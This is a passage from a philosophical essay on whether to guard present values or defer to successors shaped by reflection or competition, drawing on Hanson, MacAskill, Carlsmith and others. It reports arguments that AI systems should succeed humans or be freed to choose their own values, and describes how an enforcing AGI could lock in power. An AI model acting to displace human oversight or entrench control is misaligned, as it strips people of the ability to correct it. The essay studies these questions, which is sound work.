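Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, questions whether humanity could reach a long reflection, whether it could sustain one, and whether this would reveal the best future. Selection is one reason to doubt that humanity could sustain one. Over 10,000 years, even the small growth advantage in the first section's example would be more than enough for one group to take over. Groups that spent this time multiplying or recruiting followers could gradually displace those that spent it thinking, unless someone controlled growth as well as conquest. A longer reflection therefore gives people more time to notice mistakes but also increases how much selection can change the group of people reflecting.

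Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, criticizes the common argument that we can rely on later reflection because, if humanity survives, wiser descendants can decide whether settling space would create too much suffering. Gloor replies that a future controlled by careful, compassionate thinkers would already have avoided most of the danger. He expects most future suffering to occur where such people never gain control, and the prospect of a long reflection does not help in those cases.

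*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a broader goal called viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one of several options for what viatopia might look like.

### Whether people who reflected would agree

In one of the earlier interviews, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, is much more doubtful. It argues that even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power probably wouldn't both find the right view and be willing to act on it. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so a fairly small moral mistake could lose most of the possible value.

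Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different outlooks agree that they are good, but this agreement may not last. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, and another thinks that what matters is getting what one wants. Both want to cure diseases. With enough technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the second would consider a poor life. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

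Moorhouse and MacAskill also think past moral progress is weak evidence that people will converge on the truth. People who grew up with modern values naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction. Some improvements also happened because mistreated groups protested and organized. Chickens cannot do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

Their main argument considers what might happen if moral realism is right and some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. The true morality may strike most people as strange and demand things they don't want to do. If moral beliefs motivate people strongly, they may prefer not to learn the truth, and if moral beliefs don't motivate them, they may learn it and carry on as before. Something similar may happen now when people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity, or accept the duty and still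 don't give.

If moral realism is false, there is no independent moral truth for people's views to converge on. Each person might still try to act on the values she would hold after ideal reflection, but people start from different intuitions and disagree about what counts as a good argument. Even two utilitarians who both want to maximize pleasure would converge only if they agreed on what pleasure is and which of a vast range of possible experiences contain the most of it.

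Very capable AI advisers could correct factual errors and faulty logic, but people would still have to choose a starting point and a way of reflecting. They might also ignore the advice. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead her to spend the money on strangers, but still buy the present. The advice might also be too hard to explain, just as online privacy would be hard to explain to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

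The argument about realism seems weaker than the one about anti-realism. Nobody knows how strange the moral truth would be, and ideas that seem alien at first can become familiar over several generations. The argument about anti-realism depends heavily on the assumption that few possible futures are nearly as good as the best one. If many were, people could disagree about a great deal without losing much by anyone's standards.

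Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about bargaining. People who want an ordinary human utopia could have the Milky Way, for example, while those who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, and only a minority would need to have found the right view. But threats could ruin such bargains, and if only a few people held power, the right view might not be represented among them. MacAskill once thought the future, if humanity survives, would have less than 1% of the value it could have. These arguments have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

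### Mistakes that people can still correct

Reflection is therefore not a reliable way to reach the good. People who reflect can start from bad assumptions or follow a skilful persuader, and protecting them from competition removes one way of exposing bad reasoning. But reflection still has an important advantage over selection. People can defeat a bad argument by showing what is wrong with it, while a bad value that helps its holders grow can keep spreading even if everyone sees that it is bad. This advantage lasts only as long as people can still change course, because a society that locked in its conclusions could be stuck with a mistake even after 10,000 years of careful thought.

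Reflecting in separate communities would also help. Selection favours whatever is fit in its environment, but separate communities would probably make different mistakes, and a few might avoid the worst ones. If many of them independently reached the same conclusion, that would be some evidence for it. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if they had all consulted the same AI system, because it might reflect only what the system was good at arguing for. However, each community would miss arguments that the others had found. One compromise would be for communities to work apart at first, record their conclusions, and only then try to persuade one another.

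## Whether deferring to successors shaped by competition respects their autonomy

However carefully people reflect, their descendants may end up with values that people today would find repellent. Someone who favours deferring can say that this is for the descendants to decide, since they will have to live by those values. This argument appeals to autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own values. It is harder to assess if competition has already determined which values successors will have.

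### The argument from ancestors

In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson says that if people in the past had understood which changes were coming, most would probably have voted against most of them. About fifty years ago, for example, the public saw a nuclear-powered future unusually vividly and in effect voted no. If change has been good on the whole, he thinks, we owe this partly to widespread ignorance of the future. One can turn this into an argument for deferring:

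1. Our ancestors would have rejected many of our values and might have prevented them if they could.
2. We are glad they couldn't, and we don't think they would have had the right.
3. We stand to our successors as our ancestors stood to us.
4. We should therefore not bind our successors, even where we would object to how they live.

Hanson defended the first premise in a series of recorded conversations about AI, which the game designer Frank Lantz retells in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Lantz warns that he selected, compressed and paraphrased what people said. In his retelling, Hanson lists things about us that would trouble visitors from the ancient world: we neglect their gods and family lineages, talk back to authority, put romance above duty to family, and destroy nature on a large scale.

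Gratitude is only one reason to defer to successors. Ancient slaveholders were also confident in their values, so our confidence in ours does little to justify binding others. Successors will also know much more about their circumstances than we can. Hanson compares us to people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. Even after twenty years of thought, they would probably have learned little, because people learn about such things largely by making them. Finally, a rule against binding later generations seems fair, because each generation gives up control over the next and in return is free from control by the previous one.

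C. S. Lewis described the danger of such control in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses in *On the abolition of man*. Lewis imagined a generation that learned how to fix the values of everyone born after it. Only a small minority of that generation, the "conditioners", would choose those values for all later people. Lewis compared good teachers to grown birds that teach young ones to fly, and conditioners to a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

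Hanson had a similar worry about AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had argued that AI progress should slow down until designers could give AI systems stable, desirable goals. In his reply, reposted online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would control everything related to values to prevent unwanted change. He wrote that parents teach children values, but that most people are revolted by the idea of brainwashing children until they can no longer question what they learned. He still thought the option deserved consideration.

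### AI systems as descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson says that AI systems are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever in people codes for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems a tendency to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. He expects these systems to pass such tendencies on when they help to build better ones.

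Hanson compares fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should ever leave Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed. He thinks the proposal would be a mistake, since no space people exist yet and any who came to exist would be our own descendants. He sees AI systems as descendants too, spreading out into the space of possible minds, and he wants people to free them to choose what they will become.

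The AI researcher Katja Grace pressed Hanson on this in one of the conversations that Lantz retells. She feared a future that contained nothing she would consider good, such as one in which a number in a ledger keeps growing and nobody experiences anything. Hanson answered that people don't know which of their own goals are fundamental, and that customers who care whether AI systems have experiences could pay for ones that do. He also asked how abstract a thing she wants to preserve. Someone might accept the loss of a song if hip hop survives, or the loss of hip hop if music survives, and he saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that she has a reason to preserve whatever she values. Hanson thought trying to reduce the risk of losing it was neither feasible nor fair, because parents also let their children choose some of what they become.

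In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defends his use of the word "descendants". In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a thing's descendants are the later things it causes that share its tendency to cause more of the same. Even a pebble has descendants in this sense if it knocks other pebbles in the same direction. He considers the descendants most worth indulging to be those that inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably meet these conditions.

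One commenter objects that people care about their biological descendants because of instincts and traditions, and that calling machines "descendants" doesn't extend this concern to them. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment similarly argues that we could call computer viruses our children without owing them what we owe a child.

The definition also has little to do with autonomy. Nobody owes a pebble the freedom to choose its path, so being a descendant in Hanson's sense can't be what makes someone's choices worth respecting. For its choices to be worth respecting, an AI system would need something like values and an ability to reflect on them, and these would give it some claim to respect even if it came from another planet. Hanson's last condition, like his claim on The Trajectory that a successor must be adaptive, concerns fitness, which things without values, such as a plague,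 can also have.

It's also uncertain how much AI systems will inherit. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AI systems will fit into the human economy to the claim that they will have similar values.

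### Whether being glad is enough

The argument from ancestors relies on our being glad that nobody stopped our values from developing. Carlsmith argues in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, part of his 2024 series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", that this gladness is a poor test because almost anyone would pass it. Whatever their values, people are glad that the process that created them didn't produce someone with different values. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad we hadn't interfered.

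Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make our values more Greek. Perhaps Aristotle would have given up his defence of slavery after hearing the case against it, in which case preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. This version of the argument supports leaving room for changes that people would endorse after thinking them through.

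Hanson can't easily rely on this version, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, then following their example means letting the future become something that would horrify us after full reflection too. Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be. In Lantz's account, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects that an average ancient Greek would get over the initial shock and see a lot of good in the modern world, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that Plato might find it ordinary after living in it for a decade. But after ten years among people who all disapprove of slavery, Plato might change his mind to conform, so the change wouldn't show that reflection leads to our values.

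Carlsmith's objection doesn't defeat the argument from fairness, because that argument doesn't depend on anyone being glad. People with very different values could all have reason to accept a rule that no generation may bind the next. But such a rule gives little guidance on a process that determines which successors will exist without binding anyone.

Carlsmith doesn't think his reply justifies controlling the future tightly. In the next essay of the series, he considers the view that even slightly different values, pursued with enough power, would lead to a worthless future. Anyone who fully accepted this view would have to distrust most other humans, and even her own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values. People who want to protect present values therefore need some way to decide which differences matter.

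### Who chooses if nobody interferes

Suppose two kinds of digital mind compete for the same computers, and only one of them takes evenings off. A century later, only the kind that never rests is left, and it is content. If people had taxed overwork, the other kind might have survived and been equally content. Deferring to the successors would not have let them choose between these outcomes, because selection would have determined which successors existed and what they wanted.

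Carlsmith's example illustrates the same point without involving competition. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it towards another button, which will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. If you divert the boulder, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. By the same reasoning, if you leave the boulder alone, you haven't respected Sally's choice.

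The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment applies this to AI design. If developers can build a system that is either friendly to humans or not, someone could accuse them of brainwashing it whichever they choose. Developers who took the easier route, or chose without looking, would still determine what the system values.

The philosopher Derek Parfit studied choices of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on who has children together and exactly when. A major policy changes both, so after a few generations entirely different people exist. Suppose a country uses up its resources instead of saving them. The people alive two centuries later have lives worth living, but they are much poorer than the people who would have been alive otherwise. These poorer people would never have existed if the country had saved its resources, so the policy hasn't made them worse off.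 The policy still seems wrong, but it is difficult to explain why. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

The non-identity problem affects guarding and deferring alike. People who arrange for leisure-loving successors don't harm the workaholics who would otherwise have existed. Similarly, people who let competition produce workaholics don't make those workaholics better off than they would otherwise have been. People need some other reason to choose between these futures, such as a view about which lives are better. But the problem arises only when a choice affects who will exist. An employer who pressures existing people into giving up their evenings can clearly make them worse off.

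### How a value becomes one's own

Some philosophers would say that a successor who endorses her values is autonomous, however she came to have them. Others think a person's history matters too. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two professors. Ann works extremely hard because she has long valued doing so. Beth is more relaxed until her dean has her brainwashed overnight, without her knowledge, into sharing Ann's values. Beth now wholeheartedly endorses hard work, but Mele denies that the value is really hers, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her own mind and left her unable to give the value up.

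John Christman's test of autonomy, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), is roughly whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected properly on how she came to have it. She need not have chosen the value, but she must be able to reflect competently, and the process that gave her the value must not have distorted her reflection.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann tries to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. She argues that AI systems are increasingly able to influence people's values, so they should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new value is good. In one example, a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. A woman who joins a cult also comes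 to love jazz, but through drugs and coercive persuasion. Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person directed the change and could have stopped or redirected it. A third person, who comes to love jazz through a video recommendation system, is somewhere in between. Ammann presents her criterion as a starting point that needs more testing.

These accounts work well when an individual's values change. But selection can change the values of a whole population without changing those of any individual in it. The minds that never rest might all have grown up loving work, without anyone having bypassed their judgement or interrupted a change they were directing.

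Mele considers a designed person in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess called Diana, who can predict everything in a deterministic world, creates a zygote because she knows it will become a man, Ernie, who performs a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up and deliberates like anyone else. If Diana's plan makes him unfree, it's hard to say how he differs from someone in the same kind of world whose zygote nobody planned. Mele uses the case to challenge the view that freedom is compatible with determinism.

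Carlsmith accepts that Ernie's counterpart, Bob, would be free. In his essay on Lewis, he imagines creating Bob to love joy so that Bob will use a powerful machine to create joy instead of paperclips. Bob's body, brain and surroundings could be the same if nobody had planned him, so Carlsmith concludes that the plan doesn't make him less free. Bob can still think for as long as he likes before he chooses. Lewis treated freedom as something that later people lose when earlier people gain power over their values, but Carlsmith thinks both groups can choose freely.

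On Carlsmith's view, successors produced by competition can be as autonomous as we are. Someone may object to being part of another person's plan even if the plan leaves her abilities intact, much as she might resent learning that her parents arranged all her friendships. But that objection doesn't apply to selection, which has no plan.

### Wanting less because less is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. A person's desires adjust to what she can get, usually without her noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to be content with what one has. A poor digital worker who gradually stops wanting holidays because she can't afford them would have an adaptive preference. (Hanson's "adaptive" is a different idea, since it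 describes behaviour that helps a lineage last.)

A worker whose ancestors never wanted holidays hasn't adjusted her desires to her circumstances, so they aren't faulty on Elster's account. The population has still adapted, because the people who wanted something else disappeared.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader is concerned with preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, form under conditions that are bad for flourishing, and would probably change if people examined them and had better conditions. A person can have such preferences without having lost an earlier desire. Khader denies that they always show a lack of autonomy, since people in bad circumstances often make shrewd bargains. She therefore recommends that outsiders work with the people affected rather than simply overrule them.

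Khader's account could identify a problem with a lineage that had come to accept harmful drudgery, at least while its members would still change their minds if they could try another life. But selection might eventually leave only members who would choose drudgery under any conditions. The last part of her definition would then no longer apply, even though the drudgery harmed them as much as before. So it is risky to treat successors' stated wants as the only evidence of what is good for them.

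In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that adults must hold some of children's rights in trust until the children are old enough to use them. He discussed a 1972 US Supreme Court decision that let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. He worried that such an education might prepare a child for only one way of life. The child's later contentment wouldn't prove that the parents had done right, because her upbringing would have helped cause it.

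Feinberg's argument counts against raising successors to be incapable of questioning today's values, and against a competitive society that trains children only for whatever pays best. It has less force when someone is deciding which kind of mind to create, since a mind that could never have enjoyed music doesn't lose a musical future. Designers might still owe the mind they create the ability to revise the interests they give it.

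### Nobody chooses their first values

Those who favour deferring can answer that these tests are too demanding. Selection also produced our own capacity to reflect, and nobody chooses their first values, because choosing requires already having some. Carlsmith gives the example of a parent deciding whether to teach a child to share. The parent can't avoid the decision by asking what the child values deep down, because there may not yet be a definite answer. He describes children as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, and thinks adults remain partly clay.

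The argument that people shaped by selection can't be autonomous would also show that we aren't, since selection shaped us too. This is a good reason to reject the argument, but it doesn't show that letting competition select our successors respects them.

Another answer is that a value's origin doesn't determine how good it is. Love for children may have spread because it helped children survive, but that doesn't make it worse. Origins can still affect how confident people should be in their values. Evolutionary debunking arguments use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge the grounds for believing in them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what these arguments imply for AI alignment.

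Suppose competition would leave everyone praising constant work, whether or not constant work is good. Then

P(everyone praises it | it is good) = P(everyone praises it | it is not good),

and by Bayes' rule their praise shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how good it is. It would be evidence if they had tried other ways of life and would have objected to a bad one. The same reasoning should reduce our confidence in any present value that selection would have spread whether or not it was good, so it doesn't automatically favour guarding present values over deferring.

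### Three successors who put work first

Three hypothetical cases may help separate these arguments. Nadia, Tomas and Iris all value work above leisure, live accordingly, and can explain why. Nadia used to prefer leisure but changed her mind after weighing her friends' arguments. Tomas comes from a long line of people who loved work, and the lineages that preferred leisure have died out. Iris is an AI system that a firm designed to love work because tireless systems sell well. In this example, she is conscious and can reflect. The table applies the accounts above to each of them.

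| Question | Nadia | Tomas | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone bypass her or his control over an existing set of values? | No | No | Only if the firm retrained a mind that already had other values |
| Would learning the history make the value feel alien? | Probably not | Perhaps, if he mourns the lost lineages | Perhaps, given the firm's motive |
| Did desires shrink to fit what was available? | No | No, though his population changed | No |
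| Could she or he have stopped the change? | Yes | There was no change within his life | There was no change if she began this way |
| Did others keep alternatives open? | Yes | Only if he learned about other lives | Only if the firm left her able to revise her values |

Nadia has the strongest claim to have made the value her own. But Tomas could pass most of the tests, and so could Iris if the firm created her from scratch and left her mind open. So people who say that competition or design necessarily destroys autonomy are requiring more than these accounts do. Iris may have a separate complaint that the firm exploits her by profiting from a desire it gave her, which could be justified even if the desire is fully hers.

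Christman's test is weak in Iris's case because the firm could consider a thousand designs and build only one that would approve of its own history after careful reflection. Nothing would prevent Iris from reflecting, but the firm would have known the result in advance. Selection could affect Tomas similarly if people who felt alienated from work left fewer heirs. Iris's and Tomas's approval would then be little evidence that the process was acceptable, though the approval might still be their own.

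Suppose all three learn that constant work is making minds like theirs miserable. If each can weigh the evidence and decide to rest, their different histories matter much less. But they must also be able to act on that decision. If Tomas would lose his home after a week off, competition limits his autonomy now, whatever it did to his ancestors. The same threat would limit Nadia's autonomy, even though she reached her values by argument.

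### Creating successors and coercing them

Shaping successors' values before they exist is different from coercing them afterwards. In Carlsmith's example, Bob's creator doesn't cage him, hold a gun to his head, or install a device that shocks him when he thinks about paperclips. The boulder case and the non-identity problem suggest that choices about whom to create needn't override anyone. Mele's and Ammann's objections apply to choices that change existing people against their will. The argument from ancestors is also strongest where an earlier generation would stop later people from living as they wish.

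AI training doesn't fit neatly into either category. Carlsmith notes that current methods don't look like creating a mind from scratch, and he thinks they raise much more serious concerns about brainwashing. Developers start with a model that already has many dispositions and then alter them. There may be nobody to wrong if the model has no values of its own at that point, but if it does, training may be more like what the dean did to Beth. Nobody currently knows how to tell exactly when a model would have values of its own, so developers have some reason to be cautious about how they change it.

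Some decisions shape successors in advance and also coerce them later. Suppose people today build an AI system that will enforce a ban on weekend work for the next thousand years. The ban will restrict successors who don't exist yet and might want to repeal it. They can object even if, without the ban, other people would have been born in their place. Gregory Kavka described a similar case in 1982: a couple conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them to produce a slave. The child owes its existence to this agreement, and its life may be worth living, but slavery still wrongs it.

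Competition can also restrict successors after they exist, even if nobody gives them orders. A legal right to take weekends off gives them little freedom if everyone who uses it goes bankrupt. Someone who wants to defer to successors out of respect therefore has reason to protect them from extreme competition as well as from the preferences of earlier generations. She might support a guaranteed income, with limits on copying to keep it affordable, and leave successors free to repeal both. But if the guaranteed income slowed growth, competition might favour successors who wanted to repeal it.

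## How the source of drift divides guarding from deferring

Someone who wants to defer to successors still has to say which process may shape the successors' values. One person might accept whatever values successors reach through argument, and another might accept whichever values win out in competition. Both would call this deferring, but they would disagree about many policies. Guarding raises the same question, because a government can guard a particular value, such as leisure, or a way of changing values, such as free debate.

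Suppose a small religious group slowly becomes the majority in its country. People who trust reflection but not selection would be content if the group grew because its arguments convinced outsiders, but worried if it grew because its members had more children. People who trust selection more might see the conversions as a passing fashion and give more weight to growth that lasted many generations. Others would accept the new majority, or resist it, however it arose.

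Few of the writers discussed so far would accept both kinds of change. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, is a clearer example of someone who would. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said that AI systems will inevitably succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said succession is inevitable because humanity has no common government or point of view, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

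| Position | Closest authors | Main doubt about the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept change from reflection, resist change from selection | MacAskill, Christiano, Carlsmith, probably Bostrom | Christiano would keep some competition as a check on bad reasoning |
| Accept both | Sutton | He doesn't clearly separate the two |
| Resist both | None of these authors | Some people may hold this view about a few values only |
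| Trust selection more than reflection | Hanson | He now wants to steer culture deliberately |

MacAskill's view is the clearest. He writes that faster growth or higher fertility doesn't make a society morally superior, and that the best ways to improve moral views are "reason, reflection, and empathy". Bostrom's view is less clear because his 2004 paper is mainly about selection. In *Superintelligence* he took seriously the idea of having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. That suggests some trust in reflection, but his safety pact could undo even a wise change of mind.

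Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much, and he thinks a successor must be adaptive. But he doesn't accept whatever selection produces, since his plan to steer culture through futarchy relies on people choosing goals, and he especially fears losing truth-seeking. Wei Dai also takes a middle position. He wants competition to punish bad reasoning but doesn't claim that the winners' values are good.

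Philosophers are less likely than rulers to resist both value change through competitive selection and value change through reflection. Carlsmith describes a view that would support resisting both, on which even slightly different values would make the future worthless, but he doesn't accept that view. Trust in reflection can also depend on who is reflecting. Hendrycks resists selection and wouldn't rely on AI systems reasoning their way to kindness to secure humanity's future, but this is compatible with trusting people to reflect.

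### MacAskill and Hanson on limiting competition

Anyone who accepts reflection but resists selection needs a way to limit selection. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill observes that a culture can gain ground by conquering others, attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment, or raising more children. None of these shows that its values are better. He expects that if nobody limited this competition, ideologies that produced great military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others.

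MacAskill would therefore protect free speech and encourage cultures and political systems to experiment. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. He hopes a long reflection will eventually follow. One difficulty is the "lock-in paradox", his term for the need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

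He thinks this is urgent because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do nearly all the work people do. Software doesn't age, and people can copy it exactly. A government or company that used AGI to take over the world might therefore keep its values in force for as long as civilization lasted.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replied that MacAskill treats two different dangers as one. A single power with stable values might take over and forbid any deviation, or competition among many powers might gradually settle on the fittest values. Hanson thinks a takeover would require much more than AI systems that never die. Biologists until recently thought bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. Cities and nations can last very long, but their values change, and old software tends to stop working properly. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's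 scenarios might be sufficient, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else, and he considers that unlikely.

Hanson's main objection is that MacAskill's remedy for selection could bring about the takeover. A central power strong enough to run a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could also fix everyone's values. Competition might make values converge in the long run, but Hanson guesses they would converge much faster under central organizations, or global mobs, with the power to regulate competition. He complains that MacAskill never considers this risk. He also suspects many people support such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. He credits MacAskill with being less certain than that, welcomes the call for experiments, and thinks more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

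This objection applies much more to some of MacAskill's proposals than to others. A country can protect free speech or try a new voting system without any world authority. But an antitrust agency works because the state behind it is stronger than any company, and a body that could limit the population of China or India would have to be stronger than either country. It would be hard to keep such a body from using its power for other things.

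Hanson's two arguments are also in tension. If long-lived organizations keep changing their values, a world regulator would probably change too, and whatever it imposed might not last. He could answer that a regulator needs to last only long enough to remove its rivals, because the world would then have lost its variety even if the regulator later decayed. In that case the danger is a long period of uniform and possibly bad values, which is serious but not the permanent lock-in MacAskill fears. Hanson says permanence isn't at issue, because he expects any power that ruled Earth's civilization to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

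### How a few years of power could become permanent

MacAskill later gave a fuller account of how values could become fixed without one AI suddenly taking over, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, he describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last. It would build an AGI that understood the constitution and whose goal was to enforce it, and would make all police and military AI systems obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically run the original version to check that later versions still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

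This directly answers Hanson's point that software decays, because the original copy wouldn't change. The plan might still fail in practice, because the original AGI would have to judge much more capable later versions in circumstances its designers hadn't foreseen. It also needs developers to give the first version exactly the right goal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

Two countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty, so lock-in wouldn't require a single ruler. MacAskill also expects that people will design most future minds. A regime wouldn't need to spy on its citizens if it had designed them to support it. Existing people might modify themselves too. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and others might feel pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty.

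Rulers don't need all these abilities at the start. They might secure power for ten years, then use that time to secure it for another 20, then 40, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, if they had a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halved each time the period doubled, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing it. If the chance stayed at 10% per period, they would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and would almost certainly lose power eventually. Rulers must therefore reduce their risk of losing power from one period to the next, as well as making each period longer.

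MacAskill thinks the attempt is likely because rulers have often tried to suppress rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how valuable the future might be by about a third, and that most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking over.

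The essay moves some way towards Hanson's position. MacAskill now warns that a world government would lose outside pressure to change. He also says that the world might begin by committing only to minimal moral norms and end up with much more thorough lock-in, which is close to Hanson's objection to the lock-in paradox. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can limit competition without concentrating too much power.

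### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Strong coordination could let separate states agree to avoid such practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

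A world government might form voluntarily, perhaps as national elites merged, or through conquest. Assadi notes that Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to 15% as it industrialized, and suggests that similar growth might take a modern power from 15% to perhaps 95%. If the gain is measured in odds, as in the first section's example, the same proportional increase would take that power only to about 76%, though this might still be enough for conquest. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. Even a million years would be only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

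Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved over one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Governments have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Rivals often fail to reach such bargains because they don't know each other's strength, or because neither can trust the other to keep a promise. Countries might deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But anyone who helps build the enforcement system might sabotage it. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads for a disarmament treaty but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material.

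A defensive advantage would remove the need for agreement. The Andaman Islanders kept hunting and gathering partly because, for most of history, farmers couldn't easily reach them. Distances in space might protect communities in the same way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies completely. Until then, communities might have to rely on strategy-stealing.

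MacAskill's essay also describes all three conditions as ways values could become locked in. A world government would face no rivals, a treaty enforced by AGI might never expire, and strong defences would preserve whatever division of territory existed when they became effective. This overlap is expected, since anything that stops competition from changing values also removes one way of replacing bad ones. But the three would not be equally dangerous. Strong defences would let a cruel community stay cruel but would also protect its neighbours from conquest, whereas a world government could impose one mistake on everybody. Assadi suggests coordination may be more promising than world government, partly because he worries about global tyranny.

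### How likely an evolutionary future is

Assadi argues that if competition would inevitably determine the future without any of these conditions, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He offers no estimate of his own. As an illustration, suppose each of these probabilities is 0.6, which means each condition has a 40% chance of appearing when the earlier ones are absent. Their product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least about 22%. With equal probabilities, each condition would need a chance of nearly 80% to bring that figure below 1%.

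The formula gives a lower bound because the conditions might exist and still not help. For example, a world government could collapse or never try to restrain competition. Assadi also says the figure should be lower if humanity might first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI systems. A 20% chance of that would reduce it from 0.22 to about 0.17.

The calculation assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, which is open to doubt. If Millidge is right that competition can favour kindness and fairness, it might lead to a future many people would have chosen, which would not count as an evolutionary future. Competition might also change practices without changing values much, or have too little time to take effect. Even if selection strengthens when technological change slows, as Assadi expects, powerful agents might by then have made exact copies of their values.

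Suppose there is a 70% chance of an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent, and a 10% chance if at least one of them exists. The total is then

0.216 × 0.7 + 0.784 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23.

This is close to the original figure only because of the numbers chosen. With a 30% chance instead of 70%, the total falls to about 14%. Assadi's argument still gives a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, but anyone unsure about the premise can't treat 0.22 as a minimum.

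### Slowing AI development by agreement

Efforts in 2026 to slow AI development offer some evidence about whether rivals can limit competition by agreement. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted most of the extra time to go to making AI safer and some to public deliberation, so his plan was partly an attempt to protect reflection from competition.

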